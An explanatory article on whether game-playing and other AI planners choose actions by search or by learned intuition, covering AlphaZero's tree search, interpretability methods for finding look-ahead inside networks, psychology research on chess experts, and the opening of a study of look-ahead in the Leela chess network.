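# Does an AI planner search ahead or act on learned intuition? How to tell, and why it matters for oversight

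## Search, learned intuition, and the tools for looking inside a network

An AI agent, such as a chess program, a puzzle solver or a language model that operates a computer, can choose its actions by search or by learned intuition. In search, the agent generates several possible futures at the moment of decision, then evaluates and compares them. Learned intuition is a mapping from situations to actions that training has already fixed in the agent's weights. Machine-learning researchers call this second approach amortization, because the effort of finding good actions went into training. Research on networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write text now tries to establish whether a given network relies on search, learned intuition or both.

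Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an agent searches ahead or acts on learned intuition. Suppose two chess programs reach the same position and both give up a rook to force mate. One has played through the opponent's replies and found that all of them lose. The other has met thousands of similar positions in training and developed a strong tendency to give up the rook in them. If a pawn that blocks the king's escape were missing, the first program would find the escape when it played through the replies. The second would still give up the rook, unless its training had also taught it to tell the two positions apart. Knowing how an agent chooses its moves therefore helps predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

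Look-ahead means using a representation of at least one future move to choose the present one. It is weaker than search because it doesn't require comparing alternative lines. Recognition means choosing an action because the situation matches a stored pattern. Psychologists applied the term to chess masters long before anyone applied it to networks.

### Two optimization problems

The difference between search and amortization has a compact mathematical form. Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action and $J(a, s)$ for how good that action is in that situation. Direct optimization, of which search is the main example, solves

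$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a J(a, s)$$

afresh for every situation that comes up. Amortized optimization solves a different problem, once, during training:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[ J(\pi_\theta(s), s) \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is a policy, a function with parameters $\theta$ that maps a situation to an action, and $D$ is the distribution of situations met in training. The maximization is now over parameters rather than actions, and it favors parameters that do well on average.

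Both formulas appear, in slightly different notation, in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022). Amos explains that to amortize is to spread out a cost, in this case the computation needed for optimization. In one of his examples, a learned model solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. After training, a fully amortized model never evaluates the objective $J$ again and returns its answer in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers to an output. Amos also describes semi-amortized models, which do evaluate the objective after training, typically to improve an answer over several steps, so a model can combine a learned answer with working one out.

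Amortization is weak in rare situations because it optimizes an average over $D$. A situation that is rare in $D$ contributes almost nothing to that average, so training barely penalizes a policy for getting it wrong. Amos notes that fully amortized models do best where the solution varies predictably with the situation. Chess tactics fit that condition poorly, since moving one pawn can turn the best move into the worst.

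More computing power also affects direct and amortized optimizers differently. In *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Beren Millidge considers the limit of infinite computation, where a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem and an amortized one would reach the best prediction its training data support. A commenter objected that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, extra computation mostly provides more experience, so the data do not stay fixed. The objection has force for game-playing programs, which produce their own training data by searching.

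### How AlphaZero joins search and intuition

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, is the standard example of a system that uses both search and learned intuition. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, which is built around one neural network with two outputs. For a position $s$, the network returns a vector $\mathbf{p}$ of move probabilities and a number $v$ that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that produces $\mathbf{p}$ is called a policy network, and the part that produces $v$ is called a value network.

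On top of this network runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an ordinary program that keeps a tree of positions in memory and extends it in rounds called simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The program runs the network there, then carries $v$ back up the path to update the average value of every move on it. The rule for choosing which move to follow, as Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write it, is

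$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(a \mid s) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1 + n(s,a)} \right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found for the move so far, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move, $c$ is a constant, and $P(a \mid s)$ is the prior, the probability the policy network gave the move before the search began. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search tries them. The search therefore tries these moves early but keeps returning to them only if their values stay high. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts.

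AlphaZero trains on games against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides. From each position it keeps the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which come from the visit counts, and the final result $z$ of the game. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The last, in which $k$ is a constant, keeps the weights small. The middle term, a cross-entropy, is the one that matters for amortization. It is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the search's, so the network learns to return in a single forward pass something close to what the search needed many simulations to find. The improved policy then gives the next search better priors, and that search produces better training targets. *The Algorithm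 Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, the open chess engine used in much of the later investigation, trains its policy on visit counts in the same way.

Grill and colleagues proved that the visit proportions approximate those that maximize expected value minus a penalty for straying from the prior, which is the policy's first guess. The weight on the penalty falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. With two legal moves and $c = 1$, their formula gives a weight of 0.26 after ten simulations and 0.03 after a thousand. A longer search therefore depends less on the first guess and more on the values it finds. Still, a good first guess greatly reduces the amount of search needed. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine of the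 time, and lost none of their 100 games.

### A tree small enough to work by hand

A simple example is a position with two legal moves, a capture and a quiet move, and two possible replies to each. This gives a tree two plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) with four end positions, which the value network scores from the mover's side. After the capture, one reply leaves +0.6 and the other, a strong counterattack, leaves −0.9. After the quiet move, the replies leave +0.4 and +0.2. A competent opponent picks the reply that is worse for the mover, so the capture is worth −0.9 and the quiet move +0.2. The principal variation, the best sequence for both sides, is therefore the quiet move followed by the reply that leaves +0.2. But captures are usually good moves, and the policy network's prior is 0.8 for the capture and 0.2 for the quiet move, so a planner acting on intuition alone would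 favor the capture.

We run ten simulations of the selection rule with $c = 1$. To keep the arithmetic short, each simulation continues down to an end position, and an untried move starts with a value of zero. The opponent chooses replies by the same rule, with the signs reversed and equal priors. Ties between moves go to the move with the higher prior, and ties between replies go to the reply listed first.

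| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Move tried | Value found | New average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | capture | +0.6 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | capture | −0.9 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | quiet | +0.4 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | quiet | +0.2 | +0.30 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.43 | quiet | +0.2 | +0.27 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.38 | capture | −0.9 | −0.40 |
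| 7 | 0.09 | 0.39 | quiet | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.36 | quiet | +0.4 | +0.28 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.37 | quiet | +0.2 | +0.27 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | quiet | +0.2 | +0.26 |

The second simulation finds the counterattack, and the capture's average drops sharply. Because the capture has a large prior, the search tries it once more at simulation 6, with an equally bad result. The quiet move finishes with seven visits to the capture's three, and the program plays it.

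Training then stores the correction in the network by moving its policy toward a target of 0.3 for the capture and 0.7 for the quiet move. The old policy's cross-entropy against this target is 1.19, and the minimum, reached when the policy matches the target exactly, is 0.61. If training reaches that minimum, the network prefers the quiet move even without search.

Now suppose one enemy piece is moved so that the counterattack no longer works and the reply leaves +0.5 instead of −0.9. The capture is now worth +0.5 and the quiet move +0.2. If the network responds as it did to the old position, it still gives the quiet move 0.7, and its stored answer is wrong. A new search can correct this, but slowly. By the same rule, the first four simulations go to the quiet move and the next six to the capture, so after ten the capture leads by six visits to four. A program that stopped after four would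 have played the wrong move with no sign of an error.

Amortization doesn't make this mistake inevitable. If the training games contain enough positions of both kinds, and the network has some internal feature that separates them, gradient descent can store both answers. The risk comes from differences between positions that affect the right answer but rarely mattered in training.

### Search outside the network and search inside it

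The worked tree is an example of external search. The tree is stored in the computer's memory, and an engineer can print its visit counts or switch the search off by playing the policy's top move. It is an open question whether the network, when it runs alone, has learned to do something like a search within a forward pass. This would be internal search, and reading the source code would not reveal it.

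There is some reason to expect this, because the policy is trained to predict the output of a search, and one way to do that is to compute part of the search. Millidge argues more generally that for some problems the best learned mapping may be one that solves the problem directly. He doubted that today's networks could hold a powerful searcher, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no loops or branching. A commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of networks without loops is very large. The commenter seems right about shallow search. A network could search the tree above without a loop. One layer could evaluate all four end positions in parallel, the next could take the worse outcome for each move, and a third could compare the two results. This doesn't extend easily to deep search, because the number of positions multiplies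 with every ply while the number of layers stays fixed.

A network can also hold a plan that it never searched for. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) classify learning algorithms by whether they optimize each case separately or learn a general mapping, and by whether they produce single actions or whole sequences. One of the four combinations is the amortized plan, a learned function that maps a situation directly to a series of actions. They knew of no standard algorithm of this type, and compared the idea to the fixed action patterns that biologists describe in animals. A chess network with such a mapping would contain future moves without having compared different lines of play. Finding a future move inside a network is therefore evidence of a plan, and of look-ahead if the network uses that move, but it does not alone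 establish search.

### Tools for looking inside

To look for internal search, researchers study a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from the activations. To test for look-ahead, a researcher might run a chess network on thousands of positions, save the activations at one layer, label each position with the destination square of the move after next in the best line, and train the probe to predict that label. High accuracy on new positions means that the information can be decoded from the activations, but the probe may be partly working out the answer itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common check, training the same probe on random labels to see how well it can memorize them. Sandmann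 and colleagues compare their probes with probes trained on a network whose weights are still random.

The logit lens gets an answer from each layer of a network by feeding that layer's activations directly to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. In a chess network this gives a complete set of move probabilities at every depth, so a researcher can watch one candidate move overtake another. Sandmann and colleagues had to adapt the method for the type of network that Leela uses, by zeroing what the later layers add while keeping their rescaling steps. They then used the output from each layer to play games. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 2268 for the whole network, so the lens was picking up real chess preferences and not noise.

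Probes and the lens only observe a network, whereas activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another input to measure how much the output depends on it. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a language example in three runs. In the first two, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" produces "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" produces "Rome". In the third, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and one word with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change it. If the answer stays the same, the information that mattered was somewhere else. In chess, the two inputs are typically positions that differ by a single piece. Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use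 and interpret activation patching*).

In ablation, researchers remove a component and observe what breaks. They have to put something in its place, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the usual choices: zeros, an average value, random values, or a value resampled from another input. The choice can change the result. Zeros, for example, may push a network into a state it never enters in normal use, and the damage then reflects that abnormal state as much as the missing component. In steering, researchers instead push the activations along a chosen direction, such as one associated with attacking play, to see whether the output changes accordingly. A good steering experiment also includes pushes of the same size in random directions, because almost any large enough push will change something.

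### Why readable information may go unused

A probe could successfully decode a future move from a network that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the network gives up the rook purely because the position matches a pattern. In such positions the mate nearly always comes the same way, so the pattern also predicts the follow-up moves. A probe could then decode a move three plies ahead from features that the network uses only to recognize the pattern.

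This gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses appears even in very simple cases. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must know which one was opened last. The researchers could decode that from the model, along with how deep the nesting was and how far apart two brackets stood in the nested structure. On harder versions of the task, removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy, although the probe's readings correlated at 0.67 with true depth. The researchers also tested attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs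 by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. However, when the researchers intervened on the inputs to attention, depth and distance seemed to help the model work out where to attend, so an ablation that does no harm in one place does not prove that the model never uses the information elsewhere.

Results in larger models are similar but less clear. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, when the model was told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They split the activations into thousands of simpler features and ranked these in two ways, by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Deleting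 16 shared features flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high for the probe alone and 1% for 16 random ones. The features most aligned with the probe therefore had some effect, but alignment was a poor guide to what drove the answer, and the researchers could see this only by deleting features.

A network can also use information that a probe fails to find, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the network does not look ahead. In image networks trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer activations for the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for the same objects, but patching them no longer affected the answer. Patching can show that an activation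 matters, but not what it represents. The more convincing studies of planning therefore combine the two methods, first decoding a future move and then altering the activations that encoded it to see whether the present move changes.

Even that combination does not guarantee that the network will act on what it has computed. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles where Leela's final output is not the correct first move, even though the logit lens can read that move off an intermediate layer and interventions link it to a working look-ahead mechanism.

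## What studies of human experts found about recognition and calculation

Long before there were chess networks to study, psychologists asked whether experts recognize good moves or calculate them. They couldn't observe their subjects' thinking directly, so they inferred it from what people said, what they remembered, how long they took and which moves they chose. Much of the evidence comes from chess, partly because its ratings measure skill well. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

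### Thinking aloud

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move in a given position. In results published in 1946, the grandmasters got their bearings faster, decided sooner and chose better moves than players a few hundred rating points weaker. But the two groups hardly differed in how far ahead they looked or how many continuations they examined, and even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100. Chassy and Gobet (2011) report in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that differences in how well players understood a position were already apparent after five seconds.

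Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated de Groot's study with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. Each player had up to 30 minutes for one of de Groot's positions, and Gobet counted the moves and positions they mentioned.

| Level (Elo) | Positions mentioned | Mean depth (plies) | First moves considered | Minutes of orientation before searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
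| Masters (2200–2450) | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Stronger players looked a little deeper, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points. But they did not reliably examine more positions, and the masters concentrated on fewer first moves. The longest line, 23 plies, came from a Class A player. Gobet suspects this player couldn't judge the positions along the way and so didn't know when to stop.

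Rating still predicted the quality of the chosen move after Gobet statistically controlled for search depth and number of positions, but the variation it explained fell from 29.2% to 17.6%. Recognition may account for much of that 17.6%, but the experiment didn't measure it directly. The counts are also noisy. One player mentioned 4 positions and another 177, so with 12 players at each level, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the amount of search. Transcripts also contain only the thoughts that players notice and put into words.

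### Chunks and templates

If masters don't search much more than weaker players, their better moves must come from something else. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for the explanation in how players perceive the board. They showed a master, a Class A player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Later experiments found that strong players keep some advantage on random boards, but it is much smaller than on real ones.

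Chase and Simon concluded that masters recall positions well because they see each one as a few chunks, not because they have better memories in general. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that takes up one place in short-term memory. The researchers timed the reconstruction and treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. In a second task the original board stayed in view, and they treated the pieces placed after each glance as one chunk. A larger study, *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015), compared 25 rated players with 25 people who barely knew the rules. The rated players recalled larger chunks, and within that group the size of the largest chunk correlated with skill.

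These experiments tested memory, not the choice of moves. A master may store thousands of patterns and still choose moves by calculation, just as a probe may decode a future move that a network never uses. To connect memory to choice, Chase and Simon hypothesized that good moves come to mind as part of seeing the position. Two later results give more direct evidence about this hypothesis. Chassy and Gobet describe an experiment in which specialists in certain openings performed about 200 rating points worse on problems from other openings, so that a grandmaster performed like a master. Gobet reports work by Pertti Saariluoma in which masters who could force mate by either of two routes usually chose the longer, more familiar one. Recognition explains that preference well, but both routes won, and the masters may have calculated more carefully where a familiar move would have lost.

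Template theory, which Gobet developed with Herbert Simon, extends chunking and links recognition to search. A template is a chunk that has grown through frequent use. It has a fixed core and slots that a player can quickly fill with details of the current position, and it also brings to mind promising moves, plans and a judgment of who stands better. According to Gobet, knowing promising moves lets a player look further ahead in the same time, but knowing who stands better lets the player stop sooner. If players acquire the moves first and the judgments later, search should increase with skill and then decline. Saariluoma's data showed such a pattern, with masters examining 52 positions on average and stronger players only 23. But the theory is hard to refute by counting positions, because it can explain both more search and less.

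Chess openings may be the clearest human case of amortization. Chassy and Gobet examined 76,562 games to see how long players of different levels followed known opening moves, and estimated that a master has memorized about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge compiled search, because generations of players worked out the lines and a modern master can learn the results.

### The case for deeper search

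The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that de Groot had missed differences in search because he mostly compared very strong players with strong ones. Studies that included weaker players found that search increased with skill, and one by Neil Charness put the increase at about half a ply per 200 rating points, close to Gobet's later figure. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet then tested players on very complex positions. Stronger players searched much more than weaker ones, and some measures of search were ten times as high as in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate extensively when it is complex and they have time. De Groot's position may have been too easy to reveal this. Gobet notes that a player with enough knowledge could judge it correctly without looking more than nine plies ahead.

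Time pressure should interrupt calculation and leave fast recognition mostly intact, which would help distinguish the two, but the results conflict. Gobet cites data from speed chess and simultaneous exhibitions in which strict time limits did little harm to experts. In their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which time pressure, or counting backward while choosing a move, affected experts more than novices. They conclude that nobody yet has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

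### Inferring depth from choices

Most recent work fits models to people's choices instead of relying on verbal reports. An influential example is the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may earn money. Suppose the left option usually leads to the first place and the right option to the second, and a player chooses left but lands in the second place and wins. A learner that merely repeats whatever paid off will choose left again, while a planner will switch to right. People showed a mixture of both patterns. However, Kuperwajs and colleagues cite later arguments that a sophisticated learner can imitate the planner's pattern without planning, and that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task can appear to be acting out of habit.

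In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which looking ahead gives players a real advantage. It is a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-9 board, where two players take turns placing pieces and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions. Researchers have since given the same game to language models.

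The researchers' model of a human player starts from a quick estimate of the value of a position $s$:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s) + \varepsilon$$

Each $f_i(s)$ counts how often a certain pattern of pieces appears on the board, $w_i$ is the weight the player gives the pattern, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Before each move, the model drops some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. It then refines its estimate with best-first search, which extends the line that currently looks best for both sides.

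In the researchers' example, Black has two candidate moves, with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model expands the first move and finds three replies for White, which are worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. Because White will choose the reply worth 0.3, the first move's value drops to 0.3, and the model expands the other move next. The model discards lines that look much worse than the best one. The planning depth is the length of the principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both players, in the finished tree.

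The researchers inferred this tree from the moves a person played. They adjusted the model's pattern weights, noise, lapse rate, pruning threshold and tree size until it gave those moves the highest probability. Roughly, a small tree fits a player who blocks every immediate threat but falls into traps several plies deep, while a high lapse rate fits one who sometimes misses an immediate threat. The researchers then measured depth as the average length of the principal variation in the fitted model's trees.

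In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to. The researchers tried 22 alternative models and found that the tree search was necessary. The model was not fitted to data on response times or gaze, but its trees correlated at 0.35 with the time people took, and the squares its search visited correlated at 0.54 with where people looked. These correlations make it more likely that people really were exploring possible lines of play and not just moving as if they had.

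In the main experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one ply and their playing strength by 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and estimated that slightly worse pattern weights took away about 7. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, depth also increased and lapses declined. The app users' judgment of patterns, as measured by these weights, improved as well, perhaps because it had started out worse.

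In the time-pressure experiment, thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Their estimated search depth was about 0.6 ply greater at 20 seconds than at 5, as the researchers had predicted, but they didn't play any better. According to the fitted model, people with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. That explanation needs independent support because it comes from the same model that the experiment was meant to check.

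The model fitted individual players best at depths of 4 to 6 plies, which is more than players reported and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the figure literally. Noise accumulates along each line, so the model plans the first few plies concretely and the later ones only loosely. It also often keeps searching when its choice is no longer likely to change. Adding a rule that stops the search in such cases lowered the estimated depths, but depth still increased with skill.

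A more serious objection is that the model may leave out patterns that players use. A player who learns to recognize a formation that wins in five plies will start finding five-ply wins without calculating them. If the model doesn't include that formation, fitting it to the player's moves may make the player seem to search deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed that their fitting method does not confuse depth with the weights of patterns already in the model, and that the result holds for several versions of the model. They acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect from patterns they didn't include. In a separate memory test, skilled players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. The researchers suggest that better recognition of these features helps experts search deeper by letting them evaluate more positions per second.

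In *Searching for answers*, a response to van Opheusden and colleagues, Gobet and Waters (2023) agree that the players searched deeper as they improved, but describe the game as relatively simple. The finding may not fully apply to chess, where many important patterns are far from obvious and take years to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues also expect knowledge of such patterns to explain part of expert skill in chess and Go.

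### People facing a game for the first time

Someone who has never played a game has no stored patterns specific to it, so recognition alone should not help them much. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied this situation with 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the more than 1,000 participants. In one experiment, 238 people read a game's rules, saw an empty board and estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was.

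The best-fitting model, called the Intuitive Gamer, simulates a few complete games. At each move, it looks only one ply ahead. It scores the possible moves by how much they advance the player's own goal and obstruct the opponent's, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. Simulating about five to seven games best matched how much people's answers varied. The model explained 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgments, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A version that searched about five plies deep explained 65%, Monte Carlo tree search 60% and purely random play 47%.

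People may imagine a whole game to the end while hardly comparing alternatives along the way. Van Opheusden and colleagues found deeper search, of 4 to 6 plies, but their players were choosing moves in a game they had practiced, while the people in Collins and colleagues' experiment were judging games they had never played. Collins and colleagues found that their one-ply player also matched novices' actual moves fairly well. Together, the two studies suggest that people search deeper with practice, although only an experiment that followed the same people from their first game could show this directly.

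### When players stop to think

Online chess records how long every move takes, which gives another way to look for calculation. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million games. For each position they used the Stockfish engine to find the move that looked best after a search of depth 1 and the move that was best after a search of depth 15. The benefit of computation is the difference

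$$\Delta U = U(m_{\text{deep}}) - U(m_{\text{shallow}})$$

where $U$ is the estimated probability of winning according to the deep search. When both searches choose the same move, $\Delta U$ is zero and further thought gains nothing. When the obvious move is a blunder, $\Delta U$ is large.

Players thought longer in positions where $\Delta U$ was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on positions with a benefit of 0.4 than on positions with none. The link was somewhat stronger among better players. People can't know the benefit of a calculation before doing it, so the researchers also estimated the benefit a player could expect, given uncertainty about each move. This measure predicted thinking time even better. Players paused even when the obvious move turned out to be right, if they had no way to be sure of it beforehand.

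A player who retrieved a stored answer would have little reason to slow down in exactly these positions. But a long pause doesn't prove that the player was calculating, since unfamiliar positions may also take longer to recognize. A more informative test is whether the extra time improved the move. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on the same website. The benefit of computation was zero in the first and about 0.15 in the second. Players with longer time limits made better moves only in the second position. Weaker players gained the most, while stronger players already found good moves under the tightest limit. Strong players apparently saw quickly what weaker players had to work out, although two positions are too few to show how general this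 is.

### Recognize first, then check

Outside games, experts often have to act before they can compare many options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting companies, expecting them to compare just two options. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that most commanders considered only one. They recognized the situation as a familiar type, and a plausible action came to mind. They then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, they did it. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible option.

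Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. It involves look-ahead but not search, because the commander never ranks several possible futures. Researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and on offshore oil platforms. But the check depends on the commander's imagination, and one who has never seen a certain kind of structural damage may not imagine the collapse it will cause.

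Daniel Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition, though they had expected to disagree because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuition's errors. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions when they spot an infection before blood tests detect it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters fail the first, however experienced they are. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor whose predictions about which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was infecting them. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between.

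The conditions apply to each task separately, so the same auditor may judge accounts well but miss signs of fraud. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a false intuition can feel as certain as a sound one. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at how regular the environment is and at the person's history of learning in it. For a network, the corresponding evidence is the range of situations it was trained on and the quality of the feedback it received.

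### Which methods carry over to machines

Time limits separate recognition from calculation more cleanly in some machines than in people. Hurrying a person disturbs attention as well as calculation, whereas switching off AlphaZero's external search leaves its learned policy unchanged. To study any search inside the network, researchers have to read out earlier layers or, in networks that allow it, add extra steps of computation before the move.

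Researchers can also test AI planners on unfamiliar positions, and they can often check which positions a network was trained on far more thoroughly than they can check what a grandmaster has studied. The most useful test positions are ones that resemble a familiar pattern but require a different move, rather than random boards. Failing on them doesn't prove that a program isn't searching, because a program that searches can also go wrong if its learned evaluation misjudges the positions at the end of each line.

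As in the four-in-a-row experiments, researchers can estimate a network's planning depth by fitting a model to its moves, but the estimate may be too high if the network recognizes a pattern the model leaves out. They can also test the estimate against the network's activations, which they could not do with the human players.

Measuring thinking time reveals little about an ordinary chess network, because its forward pass has a fixed length. De Groot's think-aloud method can't be used at all, because the network produces no commentary. Language models write out their reasoning, but the text may omit much of the computation behind an answer, just as de Groot's transcripts omitted whatever his players didn't notice.

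## The case that a chess network looks ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong chess network represents its own future moves and relies on those representations to choose its current move. Their study started this line of research on chess networks, and later studies reuse its puzzles and methods.

### A network with one token per square

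The researchers studied Leela's policy network without its external search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Its developers trained it to imitate the searches of an earlier Leela model.

Estimates of the network's playing strength differ. A bot running a slightly smaller Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess, a free chess website. Sandmann and colleagues later entered the network that Jenner and colleagues studied and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, but their bot played only other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random. By either estimate, the network plays far better than most amateurs and worse than the best humans.

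Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate set of activations for each. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own 768 activations at every layer. Attention can carry information between any two squares. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a newer family of chess networks with the same layout, notes that this layout lets researchers trace a learned feature to a particular square as well as to a board position.

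At the end of the forward pass, the network scores each possible move using the activations of only two squares: the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (its target square). This led Jenner and colleagues to hypothesize that the network may also store future moves in the activations of those moves' squares.

The original network receives the preceding positions of the game as well as the current one. The researchers planned to alter thousands of positions and would have had to invent a plausible history for each, so they fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original.

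### Selecting the puzzles

The paper uses one puzzle as its example throughout. White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the black king. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. The capture opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. These three plies are the principal variation. We can call h4 the follow-up square, because White's second move lands there.

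Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a principal variation of at least three plies. They kept 22,500, or 2.5%, by applying three conditions:

- A much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network had to give the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious.

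The condition on the solver's moves removes puzzles that need little more than simple pattern matching. In a blog post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner, who led the project, recalls that the first results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and the effects often small. The results became cleaner once the team discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at sample puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results.

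The other two conditions make the future moves possible to find, because every experiment looks for one particular line inside the network. When Leela solves a puzzle, the correct line is the obvious candidate, but when it fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines. If the opponent had two good replies, the follow-up would depend on which one was played, so the researchers wouldn't know which move to look for.

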